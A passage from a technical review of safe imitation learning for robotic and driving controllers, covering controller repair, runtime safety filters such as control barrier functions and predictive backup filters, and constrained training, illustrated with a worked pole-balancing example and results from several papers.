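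This makes the constraint soft, as *Safe Planning for Self-Driving Via Adaptive Constrained ILQR* (2020) acknowledges for a similar penalty. With $M = 100$, the penalty is 1 on the boundary and 2.7 at a state 0.01 beyond it, so the solver will accept that violation if it lowers the rest of the objective by more than 1.7. A logarithmic penalty rises to infinity at the boundary, but it requires an initial trajectory that satisfies the constraints, as *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Constrained Iterative LQR in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) notes. Safe nominal trajectories would meet that requirement.

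### A slower car and an icy roundabout

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The original controller, which they trained by reinforcement learning, reached the top in 83.8 steps on average. They then required the car to arrive at a speed of at most 0.02, a limit the original controller always exceeded. Naive repair satisfied the requirement but took 89.3 steps. The minimal-deviation controller took 84.9 steps and needed no intervention in any run.

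In the second test, a network trained on a person's driving steered a car around a simulated roundabout at about 8 metres per second. The researchers then added a patch of ice and required the car to return to its lane within five seconds of leaving it. The filter used a simple bicycle model because the simulator's dynamics were unknown.

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
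|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original with filter, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Naive repair, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal-deviation repair, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The original controller left the car outside the lane after it skidded. The filter brought the car back but slowed it almost to a stop, and naive repair reproduced much of that slowing. Minimal-deviation repair avoided the slowing after 25 further rounds.

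When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the naively repaired controller still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The other repaired controller stayed near the centre. But the state includes the car's position, so either controller may have learned where the ice was instead of how to recover from a skid. Zhou and colleagues report no test with ice in another place.

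### What the repair can miss

The linear approximations can be wrong even when the dynamics are exactly linear. Suppose naive repair has changed the scalar controller from $u = -0.1x$ to $u = -0.5x$, so that a tilt of 0.5 now shrinks by 30% per step. Step 4 then tries to move the controller back toward the original. The linear equations allow a full return to $-0.1x$ because they predict that the tilt would peak at 0.55 and fall to 0.16 by the eighth step. The tilt would actually pass 0.75 at the fifth step, as it did before the repair. The equations leave out the product of the parameter change and the state change, which is large here. The filter would intervene in the next test runs and naive repair would begin again, so this kind of error wastes time but does no harm if the test runs expose it.

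A repaired controller may pass every test run and still be unsafe. Suppose every run starts at a tilt of 0.5 and lasts eight steps. The smallest repair that passes is about $u = -0.148x$. The tilt still grows by 5% per step under this repair and reaches 0.75 at the eighth step. One step later it is 0.789, and no action can stop the pole from falling. From a starting tilt of 0.6, the same controller leaves the safe set at the fifth step. Minimising the deviation favours repairs that only just pass the test.

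Zhou and colleagues collected 20 runs per round for Mountain Car and 10 for the roundabout. Even if the runs are independent, 20 runs without an intervention show only, at 95% confidence, that the filter intervenes in at most 14% of runs. For 10 runs, the bound is 26%.

New parameters can also change actions in states that needed no repair. Keeping the weights close to their old values does not prevent this, because small changes in weights can greatly alter a network's behaviour (*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, 2023). Zhou and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring how much the actions change, but only at the states on their trajectories. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023), Lu, Cleaveland and Sokolsky add a barrier to the repair objective to protect starting states from which the controller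 already succeeds. Their search then repairs as many other starting states as it can.

### Changing only part of the controller

More recent methods avoid retraining the whole network. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) object that trajectory-based repair, including Zhou and colleagues' method, works with individual trajectories and usually relies on fine-tuning, which may never finish. Their method, ReachECO, repairs controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and apply one action in each.

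ReachECO computes sets that contain every state the system could reach. If such a set touches the failure set, the algorithm searches for other actions, going back one step at a time when an intervention would come too late. It then chooses one action for each cell it changes, so that together these actions resolve all the failures found, and leaves every other cell unchanged. The algorithm may not return a controller, but if it does, no trajectory from the chosen starting region can fail within the period covered by the proof, provided the model is correct.

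Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers that could hit the car ahead. When the methods had the exact set of states from which a crash was unavoidable, ReachECO changed 8% of the cells, while supervised fine-tuning of the same type of controller changed 97%. In another test, a car controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the reachability computation found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The violation may have been a real but rare danger, or an artifact of computed sets that were larger than the true ones. All the tested systems had few dimensions.

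In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) repair controllers when new obstacles appear after deployment. They draw a box around the new obstacle and leave the controller unchanged outside it. Inside the box, they first try to prove the old controller safe by adjusting the function that certifies its safety. If that fails, they adapt the controller as well, and if that also fails, they retrain both. The repair succeeded for five new obstacles on each of four small benchmarks and reduced the average reward by 16.2%. Full retraining mostly ran out of time, and where it succeeded, the local repair was 17.3 times faster. In the two benchmarks where the researchers varied the size of the box, the repair failed when they shrank it to 60% of its usual size.

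### Adapting the expert while the copy learns

PLATO, an earlier method, changes trajectories during training so that the copy needs less correction later. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, use an MPC expert that moves towards the states the copy would visit but still tries to avoid danger. At each step the expert minimises

$$J_t(\pi \mid x_t) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(u \mid x_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(u \mid o_t)\big),$$

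where $J_t$ is the expected future cost, $o_t$ is what the copy observes, and the second term penalises disagreement with the copy $\pi_\theta$. The system receives the resulting action. A second optimisation without the penalty provides the training label, so the copy learns what ordinary MPC would do in that state. After each batch of data, the copy trains on everything collected so far. With $\lambda = 0$ this is behaviour cloning, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches DAgger.

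Kahn and colleagues prove a bound that, like DAgger's, grows linearly with the episode length $T$ if the expert recovers quickly from mistakes. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be large enough to keep the divergence between expert and copy below the order of $1/T^2$. An expert that follows a poor copy this closely can offer little protection. In their experiments, Kahn and colleagues instead raised $\lambda$ from zero until the expert's own cost began to increase.

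Safety also depends on how steeply the cost rises near unsafe states. Suppose that at a tilt of 0.7 ordinary MPC would apply $-0.15$ and an untrained copy would do nothing. If the two terms influence the expert equally, it applies $-0.075$ and the next tilt is 0.765, which is outside the safe set.

Kahn and colleagues tested PLATO on a simulated quadrotor in a winding canyon and a forest, where the copy received laser distances or a small camera image. The expert averaged less than one crash per two-minute round of flight, about the same as ordinary MPC. DAgger crashed much more often once the copy began to take control. Some versions of DAgger produced equally good copies, but more slowly. The difference was greatest when training moved from the canyon to the forest, because DAgger had to fly a copy that had never encountered trees.

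## Can a safety filter at run time keep a copied controller safe?

A safety filter checks every action the copied controller proposes and replaces only the unsafe ones. The safety argument depends only on the filter, so engineers can combine the filter with any copied controller without retraining.

A filter can make even an expert safer. In Cao and Borrelli's simulated car races, the MPC expert broke the limits on position or heading in 31 of 120 runs. With a filter it never broke them, and its average lap time rose only from 5.171 to 5.219 seconds. A copy trained on the filtered expert but run without a filter broke the limits in 24 of 360 runs, so safe training labels did not make the filter unnecessary.

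### The nearest acceptable action

The most common filter uses a control barrier function $h$. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, $\dot x = f_1(x) + f_2(x)u$, the filter solves this problem at every moment:

$$\min_{u \in \mathcal U}\ \lVert u - \pi_\theta(x)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f_1(x) + f_2(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

If the copy's action $\pi_\theta(x)$ satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise the filter moves the action by the shortest distance that makes the inequality hold. For a robot arm, a computer can solve this quadratic programme in less than a millisecond.

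Suppose a robot directly controls its velocity and is 0.5 metres from a round pillar. Let $h$ be the distance in metres and $\alpha(h) = h$. The robot may then approach the pillar at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the copy commands 1 metre per second towards the pillar and 0.3 sideways, the filter halves the approach speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot slides around the pillar. If the copy steers straight for the centre, the robot slows down in front of the pillar and does not get past it.

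The pole in the scalar example gets stuck in the same way. The filter picks the nearest action that keeps the next tilt within 0.75. After the gust tilts the pole to 0.5, the copy applies $-0.07$ at every step, and the filter leaves this unchanged until the tilt reaches 0.723. The copy's action would then bring the next tilt to 0.798, so the filter replaces it with $0.75 - 1.2(0.723) = -0.118$. The next tilt is 0.75, where the filter has to apply the full $-0.15$ at every step. The pole then stays at 0.75 without falling or returning upright, because the copy's correction is always too small and the filter adds only enough to keep the tilt within 0.75.

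The guarantee holds only if the system starts inside the safe set, the model is correct, the state is known exactly, and the filter can find an acceptable action at every state in the set. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* that actuator limits or conflicting constraints can leave the quadratic programme without a solution. In the scalar example, this happens if the designer uses the constraint set $|x| \le 1$ as the safe set. The filter then accepts every action until the tilt is 0.995, where it needs a correction of $-0.194$ but the motor can deliver only $-0.15$. Engineers can turn the hard constraint into a soft one by relaxing the inequality and penalising violations, or they can switch to a certified backup controller.

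### A backup plan for every action

A predictive filter does not need a formula for the safe set. It accepts an action only if the system could still reach safety afterwards. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, apply this idea to copies that propose a whole sequence of actions:

1. Predict the motion that the next few proposed actions would produce.
2. Check that the robot hits nothing during that motion.
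3. Look for a backup plan that starts where the motion ends and brings the robot safely to a stop.
4. If both checks succeed, carry out the proposed actions and store the new backup plan. If either fails, follow the previously stored backup plan for a while, then consult the copy again.

The robot therefore always has a backup plan that has passed the check. If the search overlooks a possible plan, the robot becomes more cautious but no less safe. The guarantee holds only if the robot starts with a valid backup plan and its prediction errors stay within the check's margins. The robot must also be safe whenever it is stopped, and it isn't if someone can push an obstacle into it.

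Cao and Borrelli's filter is of this type. It tests 57 actions around the proposed one, each followed by a backup controller that brakes and steers towards the middle of the track. An action passes if the car stays within slightly narrowed track limits for 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. As in MPC, passing this test proves lasting safety only if the plan ends in a known safe set.

### Switching near the boundary

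A reachability filter uses the value function $V$ and a safe controller $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, which picks the action that leads to the highest value of $V$. It checks the state to which the copy's action would lead:

$$u = \begin{cases} \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } V\big(f(x,\pi_\theta(x))\big) > \delta,\\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes such a rule with a margin $\delta$ close to zero. The guarantee holds only if $V$ is correct for the real dynamics and every possible disturbance. In the scalar example, a filter that allows for a disturbance of 0.05 overrides the copy as soon as the gust has passed, because the filter's safe set ends at 0.5.

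The table compares the filters on the run from 0.5, without disturbances. The predictive filter's backup plan applies full correction for at most 13 steps and ends at a tilt of 0.3 or less.

| Filter | Tilt at first intervention | Action applied instead of −0.07 | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest action that keeps the next tilt within 0.75 | 0.723 | −0.118 | Stays at 0.75 |
| Nearest action that uses at most half the remaining distance to 0.75 | 0.661 | −0.088 | Creeps towards 0.75 |
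| Predictive filter | 0.661 | −0.15 | Varies between 0.63 and 0.71 |
| Reachability filter, $\delta = 0$ | 0.723 | −0.15 | Varies between 0.67 and 0.75 |

The last two filters reduce the tilt, but they return control to the copy as soon as its next action is acceptable, and the copy lets the tilt grow again. The predictive filter would do better if it completed its backup plan. From 0.661, full correction brings the tilt to 0.29 in nine steps. The copy can recover from any tilt below 0.35, so it would then bring the pole upright by itself. Whether a filtered copy completes its task can therefore depend on where the filter hands back control.

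### Handing control back to the expert

During training, SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, two later versions of DAgger, let the copy act only while it appears to agree with the expert, who otherwise takes over. SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict from the current observation whether the copy's action differs from the expert's by more than a threshold. If the network predicts that it does, the expert takes control, and the expert's actions become new training data. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies on the same data. They keep control only if their average action is close to the expert's and they agree with one another, since wide disagreement suggests an unfamiliar state.

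In the scalar example, the copy's action differs from the expert's by 0.08 at every tilt above 0.21. With a threshold of 0.05, the expert takes over at a tilt of 0.5 and brings it to 0.128 in five steps, after which the copy brings the pole upright. With a threshold of 0.1, the expert never takes over and the pole falls. Disagreement among several copies would not help if they all hold their last value outside the data, because they would all propose $-0.07$.

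Being close to the expert is not the same as staying in a safe set. At a tilt of 0.3, a copy could push the pole outwards with 0.1, which is 0.25 away from the expert's action, and the next tilt would still be a safe 0.46, whereas at 0.75 there is no room for outward error at all. A copy that stays within $\tau$ of the expert can be treated like an expert with a disturbance of size $\tau$, and it is certain to keep the tilt only within

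$$|x| \le \frac{0.15-\tau}{0.2}.$$

For $\tau = 0.05$ this is 0.5. From a tilt of 0.6, a copy within the threshold could apply $-0.10$ and let the tilt grow to 0.62. A threshold therefore guarantees safety only if someone has worked out the corresponding safe set and the system starts inside it.

Jung and colleagues class EnsembleDAgger as a method that limits the probability of a violation rather than one that enforces hard constraints. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, object that SafeDAgger is impractical for robots that work on their own because it needs supervision while the robot runs.

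### Barrier shielding for learned controllers

In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a barrier filter on controllers learned from demonstrations. They also learned the barrier function, from states labelled as safe or nearly dangerous. A network learned to output positive values for the safe states and negative values for the others. The filter then chose each action as follows:

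1. Draw a batch of actions from the probability distribution that the learned controller outputs.
2. Use a model of the dynamics to find which of them satisfy the barrier inequality.
3. If there are too few, spread the distribution out, mainly along the directions that appear dangerous, and draw again.
4. Apply the average of the acceptable actions if it also satisfies the inequality. Otherwise apply the acceptable action nearest to that average.

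The check in step 4 is necessary because the average of two safe actions can be unsafe, as when one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right.

The learned controller came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of GAIL that infers a reward from the demonstrations.

| Task | Dangerous runs, unfiltered | Dangerous runs, filtered | Success, unfiltered | Success, filtered |
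|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among 16 moving cars (simulated) | 75.4% | 4.2% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Pushing a tall block without toppling it (simulated) | 31.3% | 0% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Cutting food next to a person's arm (real robot) | 100% | 0% | 80% | 90% |

The last row comes from only ten runs per method. In the driving task, at least 46% of the filtered runs were safe but unsuccessful, like the pole that hangs at 0.75. In the block task, the filter nearly doubled the success rate, because a toppled block counts as both a safety failure and a task failure.

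Yang and colleagues claim empirical safety but no guarantee. On a simple system with a known barrier function, their learned function classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. Training only separates states labelled safe from those labelled unsafe. It does not ensure that an acceptable action exists wherever $h$ is positive, so the filter can fail in the same way as one built on $|x| \le 1$. Yang and colleagues also report strong performance when up to half of the training labels were wrong. But if half of the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about danger, so an accurate barrier function cannot explain good performance in that test.

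### Diffusion planners and action sequences

Many recent copied controllers are diffusion policies that generate a whole sequence of actions or planned states. A safety filter can act on the sequence after the network generates it or during generation.

SafeDiffuser, from Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, takes the second approach. A diffusion planner starts with a random sequence of states and removes some of the noise at each of many denoising steps. SafeDiffuser treats this process as a control system whose "action" $v_k$ is the rate at which the $k$th planned state changes. At each denoising step it solves a quadratic programme that keeps $v_k$ close to the network's own change $\hat v_k$:

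$$\min_{v}\ \sum_k \lVert v_k - \hat v_k\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(x_k)\cdot v_k \ge -\alpha(b(x_k)) \text{ for every } k,$$

where $b$ is non-negative at the states that obey the constraint. Because the random starting sequence usually violates the constraint, the inequality also has to pull states back inside. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the finished plan satisfies the constraint with probability almost 1. In practice a margin is still useful. If $\alpha$ is linear, the inequality may only shrink a violation by a constant factor at each small step, so a state that starts inside an obstacle could end very slightly inside it.

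The constraint can also trap planned states at the edge of an obstacle while the rest of the plan goes around it. Xiao and colleagues offer two variants that allow violations early in denoising and enforce the constraint strictly only near the end.

Their guarantee covers the planned states but not the motion between them. In the scalar example, a plan might go from a tilt of 0.74 to 0.70. Both states are in the safe set, but the move requires an action of $-0.188$, more than the motor can deliver. *SafeDiffuser* therefore leaves safety between the planned states to a lower-level controller. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) address the dynamics directly by using MPC to refine the trajectory at each denoising step, while barrier functions guide the sampling. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods in simulations with static and moving obstacles, and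 they also tested it on a real robot arm.

RAIL leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and filters its output. It calculates a volume that contains every position of the arm between two planned states, so a collision cannot slip between them. Jung and colleagues report the share of runs that completed the task without any violation:

| Task and copy | Safe success, unfiltered | Safe success with RAIL |
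|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 15% | 97% |
| Large maze, diffusion policy | 15% | 95% |
| Moving a can, diffusion policy | 58% | 68% |
| Moving a can, ACT | 62% | 58% |

ACT is a different network that also predicts action chunks. The maze results overstate the filter's benefit for a copy of a safe expert, because the training data included trajectories that broke the safety rules. They do show that the filter and the copied controller can complement each other, since the backup planner alone completed only 58% of runs in the medium maze. The can task used safe demonstrations, but the unfiltered copies often pushed other objects aside to reach the can, which the filter did not allow.

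With the filter, the diffusion policy took nearly twice as many steps to move the can. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policy and the filter often worked against each other. RAIL also did worse with longer action sequences. Across eight versions of the diffusion policy, it raised safe success by an average of 9.25 percentage points when the robot executed eight actions at a time, but by only 2.25 points with sixteen. For ACT, safe success rose by 2 points with eight actions and fell by 7.2 points with sixteen. This may be because the filter rejects a whole sequence if any part of it is unsafe, and a longer sequence is more likely to contain an unsafe part.

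### Braking instead of swerving

A filter can keep the system safe but push it into states that the demonstrations never covered, where the copy performs poorly. To avoid this, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, let the filter change the robot's speed but not its path. Their path-consistent filter works in four steps:

1. Turn the copy's next few actions into a path, and compute the fastest motion along it that the robot's limits allow.
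2. Consider following this motion for one more short interval and then braking to a stop on the same path.
3. Compute every place the robot could occupy during this manoeuvre, and every place a person or object could reach in the same time.
4. Continue if the two regions do not overlap. Otherwise carry out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

For tasks that involve contact, such as taking a block from someone's hand, an overlap is acceptable if the robot's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold. The copied controller receives images and joint angles but no velocities, so moving slowly does not make its input unfamiliar.

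The proof requires that the robot starts in a safe state and that there are known limits on its tracking error, the measurement errors, and how fast people and objects can move. The robot must also be able to remain safe when stopped, which is usually true of a robot arm but not of an aeroplane, because it cannot stop in mid-air.

On a real robot arm working near people, the copied controllers succeeded in 79% of trials without the filter and 80% with it. The filter removed all safety violations; without it, the controllers were in violation 56% of the time. A violation means that the robot could have hit the person too hard under worst-case assumptions, so the 56% is not a collision rate.

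Römer and colleagues compared their filter, which uses path-consistent braking, with a barrier-function filter on a task where the robot sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. The copy succeeded in 80% of 30 trials with braking and in 43% with the barrier filter. The barrier filter often pushed the arm away from the person into positions outside the training data, and the copy then had trouble returning. In simulation, average success was 69–72% with braking and 4% with the barrier filter. The 4% rate is so low that some of the difference in simulation may come from how this barrier filter was designed or tuned.

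Braking works best when the obstacle moves away by itself. If the obstacle stays, the robot waits. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

Ahmed and colleagues steer a robot arm off its intended path only to keep it in familiar states. They score each arm position by whether the arm's camera can see the goal and whether the image resembles those in the demonstrations. A quadratic programme then keeps the arm where the score is high enough. In a real sorting task with clutter, success rose from 50–60% to 82–84% for one of their two copied controllers and from 65–70% to 86% for the other.

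The paper calls this an "execution guarantee", but the guarantee is only that the copied controller will do as well as it can, and the filtered robot still failed in about one run in seven. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can move in any direction and that nothing new blocks its view of the goal. Because the familiar region is not defined by a failure set, the robot can stay inside it and still collide with something.

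### When the model or the state is only an estimate

Small errors in the model can invalidate a filter. Suppose the tilt in the scalar example really grows by a factor of 1.22 per step, while the filter uses 1.2. The true safe set then ends at $0.15/0.22 = 0.682$ instead of 0.75. Starting from 0.5, the filter accepts the copy's first four actions, which bring the tilt to 0.721. The filter then intervenes for the first time, but it is already too late to keep the pole from falling.

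Measurement errors have a similar effect. If the model is correct but the sensor reads 0.703 when the tilt is 0.723, the filter applies $-0.094$ instead of $-0.118$, and the next tilt is 0.774. If the designer knows that readings can be off by up to 0.02, the filter can use the most dangerous tilt consistent with the reading, here 0.723, and apply the correct $-0.118$.

Römer and colleagues take this worst-case approach for both the robot and the people around it. The approach makes the filter more cautious and fails if a real error exceeds the assumed limit. Zhao, Yan and colleagues describe two alternatives for barrier filters. One estimates disturbances while the system runs and compensates for them, and the other learns the model's errors from data. The learned corrections can reduce unnecessary caution, but they typically offer a probability of safety or evidence from tests instead of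 certainty.

RAIL assumes access to the true state of the robot and all relevant objects. Its limits on joint acceleration come from the demonstrations, plus a small margin, so the collision check could miss part of a motion if the copy commands a sharper movement. In the test on a real arm, a camera located the obstacles using printed markers, and Jung and colleagues assumed that the obstacles would not move. The filter took about 0.42 seconds per plan. It also has to predict what the copy will observe after the current actions, which is much harder if the copy works from camera images.

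### Filters that work from images

Some failures, such as spilling a drink, are hard to describe with positions and distances. A *latent safety filter* works directly from camera images. It relies on a *world model*, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) builds the filter in these steps:

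1. Train the world model on recorded robot data.
2. Train a classifier to recognise failures from the latent state.
3. Learn a value function and a safe controller from simulated futures that the world model generates.
4. At run time, encode the current image, predict the latent state that the copy's action would produce, and switch to the safe controller if its value is too low.

In one of the paper's tests, the latent state had 544 dimensions, too many for an exact solution. The value function is a neural network trained by a form of reinforcement learning, and it can be wrong.

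Later work changes parts of this design. Abrupt switching can disrupt the copy's task, so *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses the learned value function as a barrier function and looks for the smallest correction that is sufficient. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new constraint at run time by providing an image of what to avoid. During training, it treats images from the recorded data as possible constraints.

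These filters do not need hand-written equations, but each learned part can introduce errors. The classifier can miss a failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* warns that a world model can also predict a plausible but false future in situations its data do not cover. The filter may then accept a dangerous action.

The encoder can also discard information that safety depends on. Suppose an encoder in the scalar example rounds every tilt to the nearest tenth, so that tilts just above 0.65 and just below 0.75 both become 0.7. The copy's action of $-0.07$ moves the lower tilt to about 0.71, which is safe, but moves the higher one to about 0.83, which is unsafe. A filter that receives only 0.7 cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must either accept the action in both, which is dangerous, or reject it in both, which is more cautious than necessary.

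*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this unnecessary caution and compares three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including the labels when training the world model, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. In the first design, the labels cannot influence what the encoder keeps, so a better classifier cannot recover details the encoder has discarded.

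## Can the constraints be built into imitation training?

A safety filter corrects the learned controller's actions one at a time, but the controller doesn't learn from the corrections. Constrained training uses the same knowledge of the safe set while the network is learning to imitate. In *Differentiable Constrained Imitation Learning for Robot Motion Planning and Control*, Diehl, Adamek and colleagues (2022) distinguish methods that change the training loss from methods that project the network's output onto the set the constraints allow.

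### Penalties and multipliers

The simplest change to the loss is a penalty for unsafe actions. Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of actions that keep the next state in the safe set, and let $\Pi(u)$ be the action in that set nearest to $u$. For one recorded state with demonstrated action $\bar u$, the loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\lVert \pi_\theta(x) - \bar u\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(x) - \Pi(\pi_\theta(x))\rVert^2 .$$

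The penalty is zero for every safe action, so an error past the safe limit adds more to the training loss than an equally large error in a safe direction. Ordinary behaviour cloning weights both errors equally.

In the scalar example, suppose a careless demonstrator applies $-0.07$ at a tilt of 0.723, where safety requires $-0.118$ or lower. With $\lambda = 10$, the loss is smallest at

$$u = \frac{-0.07 - 10(0.118)}{11} \approx -0.1136 .$$

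The next tilt is 0.754, just outside the safe set. The squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, while the imitation term pulls the action towards $-0.07$, so the two balance slightly on the unsafe side. Cao and Borrelli prove that this happens for any finite weight if the imitation loss has a nonzero slope at the best safe action. The remaining violation equals the size of the imitation loss's gradient at the balance point, divided by $\lambda$.

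A weight of 1,000 would reduce the violation here to 0.00005 but would also require smaller training steps. For this loss, gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below $2/(1+\lambda)$, or about 0.002. At states where every action is safe, each step then moves the controller's action at most 0.2% of the way to the demonstrated action.

Engineers can also leave a margin. If the penalty starts at $-0.1228$ instead of $-0.118$, a weight of 10 gives exactly $-0.118$. Another option is to leave the distance unsquared, which keeps the penalty's full slope right up to the limit, so in this example any weight of at least 0.048 is enough. But the slope then changes abruptly at the limit, and fixed-size gradient steps can jump back and forth across it. Diehl and colleagues used an unsquared penalty in their driving experiments. Squaring it lowered their method's driving score by about 15%,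 which they attribute to the squared term's sensitivity to outliers.

*Primal-dual* methods adjust the weight during training. In the example, they add $\mu(u + 0.118)$ to the imitation loss, with the multiplier $\mu$ starting at zero. After the network has adapted, they raise $\mu$ in proportion to the remaining violation, or lower it if the action is safer than necessary. If $\mu$ changes by half the violation each time, the best action moves from $-0.07$ to $-0.094$, $-0.106$ and $-0.112$. It approaches $-0.118$ as $\mu$ approaches $0.048$, the value that exactly cancels the pull toward the demonstrated action. A different state would need a different multiplier, so a single one shared across the data set cannot achieve this balance everywhere.

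*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) trains a policy to match how often the expert visits each state and takes each action, and adjusts multipliers to balance this aim against keeping the policy's actions varied. It has no explicit constraint, so the policy can learn about a limit only from how the expert behaves near it.

### Projection inside the network

A *projection layer* enforces the constraint instead of encouraging it. This last layer of the network replaces the raw action with the nearest safe one, both in training and at run time. At run time it acts as a filter. During training, the loss applies to the projected action, so the rest of the network can adapt to the projection.

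This adaptation can fail because different unsafe actions produce the same output. Suppose the expert applies $-0.15$ at a tilt of 0.723 and the network's raw action is $-0.07$. The layer outputs $-0.118$, as it would for a raw action of $-0.08$. A small change in the network's weights therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the network never learns the expert's stronger correction. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When an action has several components, the gradient loses only the part perpendicular to the limit. A common remedy is to penalise the distance between the raw and projected actions. This moves the raw action towards the limit, and once it is past the limit, the imitation loss has an effect again.

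Diehl and colleagues apply the idea to whole plans, with gradient steps in place of an exact projection:

1. The network proposes a sequence of actions.
2. A model of the dynamics computes the resulting states, so the plan automatically agrees with the model.
3. A few gradient steps change the actions to reduce any constraint violations.
4. Training compares the corrected plan with the expert's and penalises the violations that remain.

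The correction may not converge if the first plan is far from satisfying the constraints. The penalties in step 4 train the network to produce first plans close enough for the correction to converge.

In 76 test runs with a simulated robot among round obstacles, plain imitation led to three collisions, penalties alone to five, and the full method to none. Even with no collisions in 76 runs, the true collision rate could be almost 4%. On 25 routes in a driving simulator, the full method succeeded on 96% and penalties alone on 92%, a difference of one route. Plain imitation succeeded on 36%, or 52% with a better-tuned tracking controller, so penalties seem to account for most of the improvement in driving. The plans covered only three or four seconds and did not have to end in a known safe set, so they did not guarantee lasting safety.

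The gradient steps can correct a car that already violates the constraints, whereas some exact projection methods would find no solution. When Diehl and colleagues started the car in the wrong lane, in violation of the constraints, their method steered it back within four seconds.

### Adversarial imitation with a fail-safe layer

Behaviour cloning compares single actions at the expert's states. GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), compares the behaviour that results when the copy acts for itself. The copy and GAIL's second network, the *discriminator* $D$, compete over the objective

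$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(x,u)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log(1-D(x,u))].$$

The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a loop with three steps:

1. Run the current copy and record its states and actions.
2. Train $D$ to output values near 1 for the copy's pairs and near 0 for the expert's.
3. Improve the copy by reinforcement learning with $\log D$ as the cost, plus a term that rewards varied actions.

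If the copy produces a pair three times as often as the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 for it, and the cost is $-0.29$. If the expert produces the pair three times as often as the copy, the output is 0.25 and the cost is $-1.39$. The copy can thus lower its cost by choosing pairs that it produces less often than the expert. Reinforcement learning adds up the cost over a whole run, so the copy also learns to avoid actions that would later take it away from the expert's usual states. This counteracts the compounding errors of behaviour cloning, but training requires running partly trained copies, normally in simulation.

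Nothing in GAIL's objective prevents a collision. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, put a safety layer between the copy and the simulated car. At each step, their method works as follows:

1. The network draws a raw action, here an acceleration along and across the road, from a probability distribution.
2. The method divides all possible actions into boxes and tests sample actions for each box. A sample is safe if emergency braking or an evasive manoeuvre could still prevent a collision afterwards, whatever the other cars do within their physical limits.
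3. It accepts a box only if the samples imply that every action in it is safe. One version tests the centre and requires a safety margin larger than any possible change within the box. Another tests the corners.
4. If the raw action lies in an accepted box, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the layer moves it to the corresponding position in the nearest accepted box.
5. If no box passes, the car follows the evasive or braking manoeuvre stored at an earlier step.

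In the scalar example, one could divide the motor's range into six boxes of width 0.05. At a tilt of 0.7 the safe actions run from $-0.15$ to $-0.09$, so only the box from $-0.15$ to $-0.10$ is entirely safe. The layer turns a raw action of $-0.07$ into $-0.12$ and one of $-0.06$ into $-0.11$. It also turns $-0.095$ into $-0.145$, although $-0.095$ was already safe, because its box also contains unsafe actions.

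Moving whole boxes lets us calculate how likely the copy is to take each action, which the reinforcement learning step requires. For example, the probability density at $-0.12$ is the sum of the original densities at $-0.12$, $-0.07$, $-0.02$, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.13, because the layer maps all six to $-0.12$. A nearest-action projection would instead concentrate probability on the limit itself, where no finite density exists. But with boxes, the output jumps where two boxes meet, which can make training harder.

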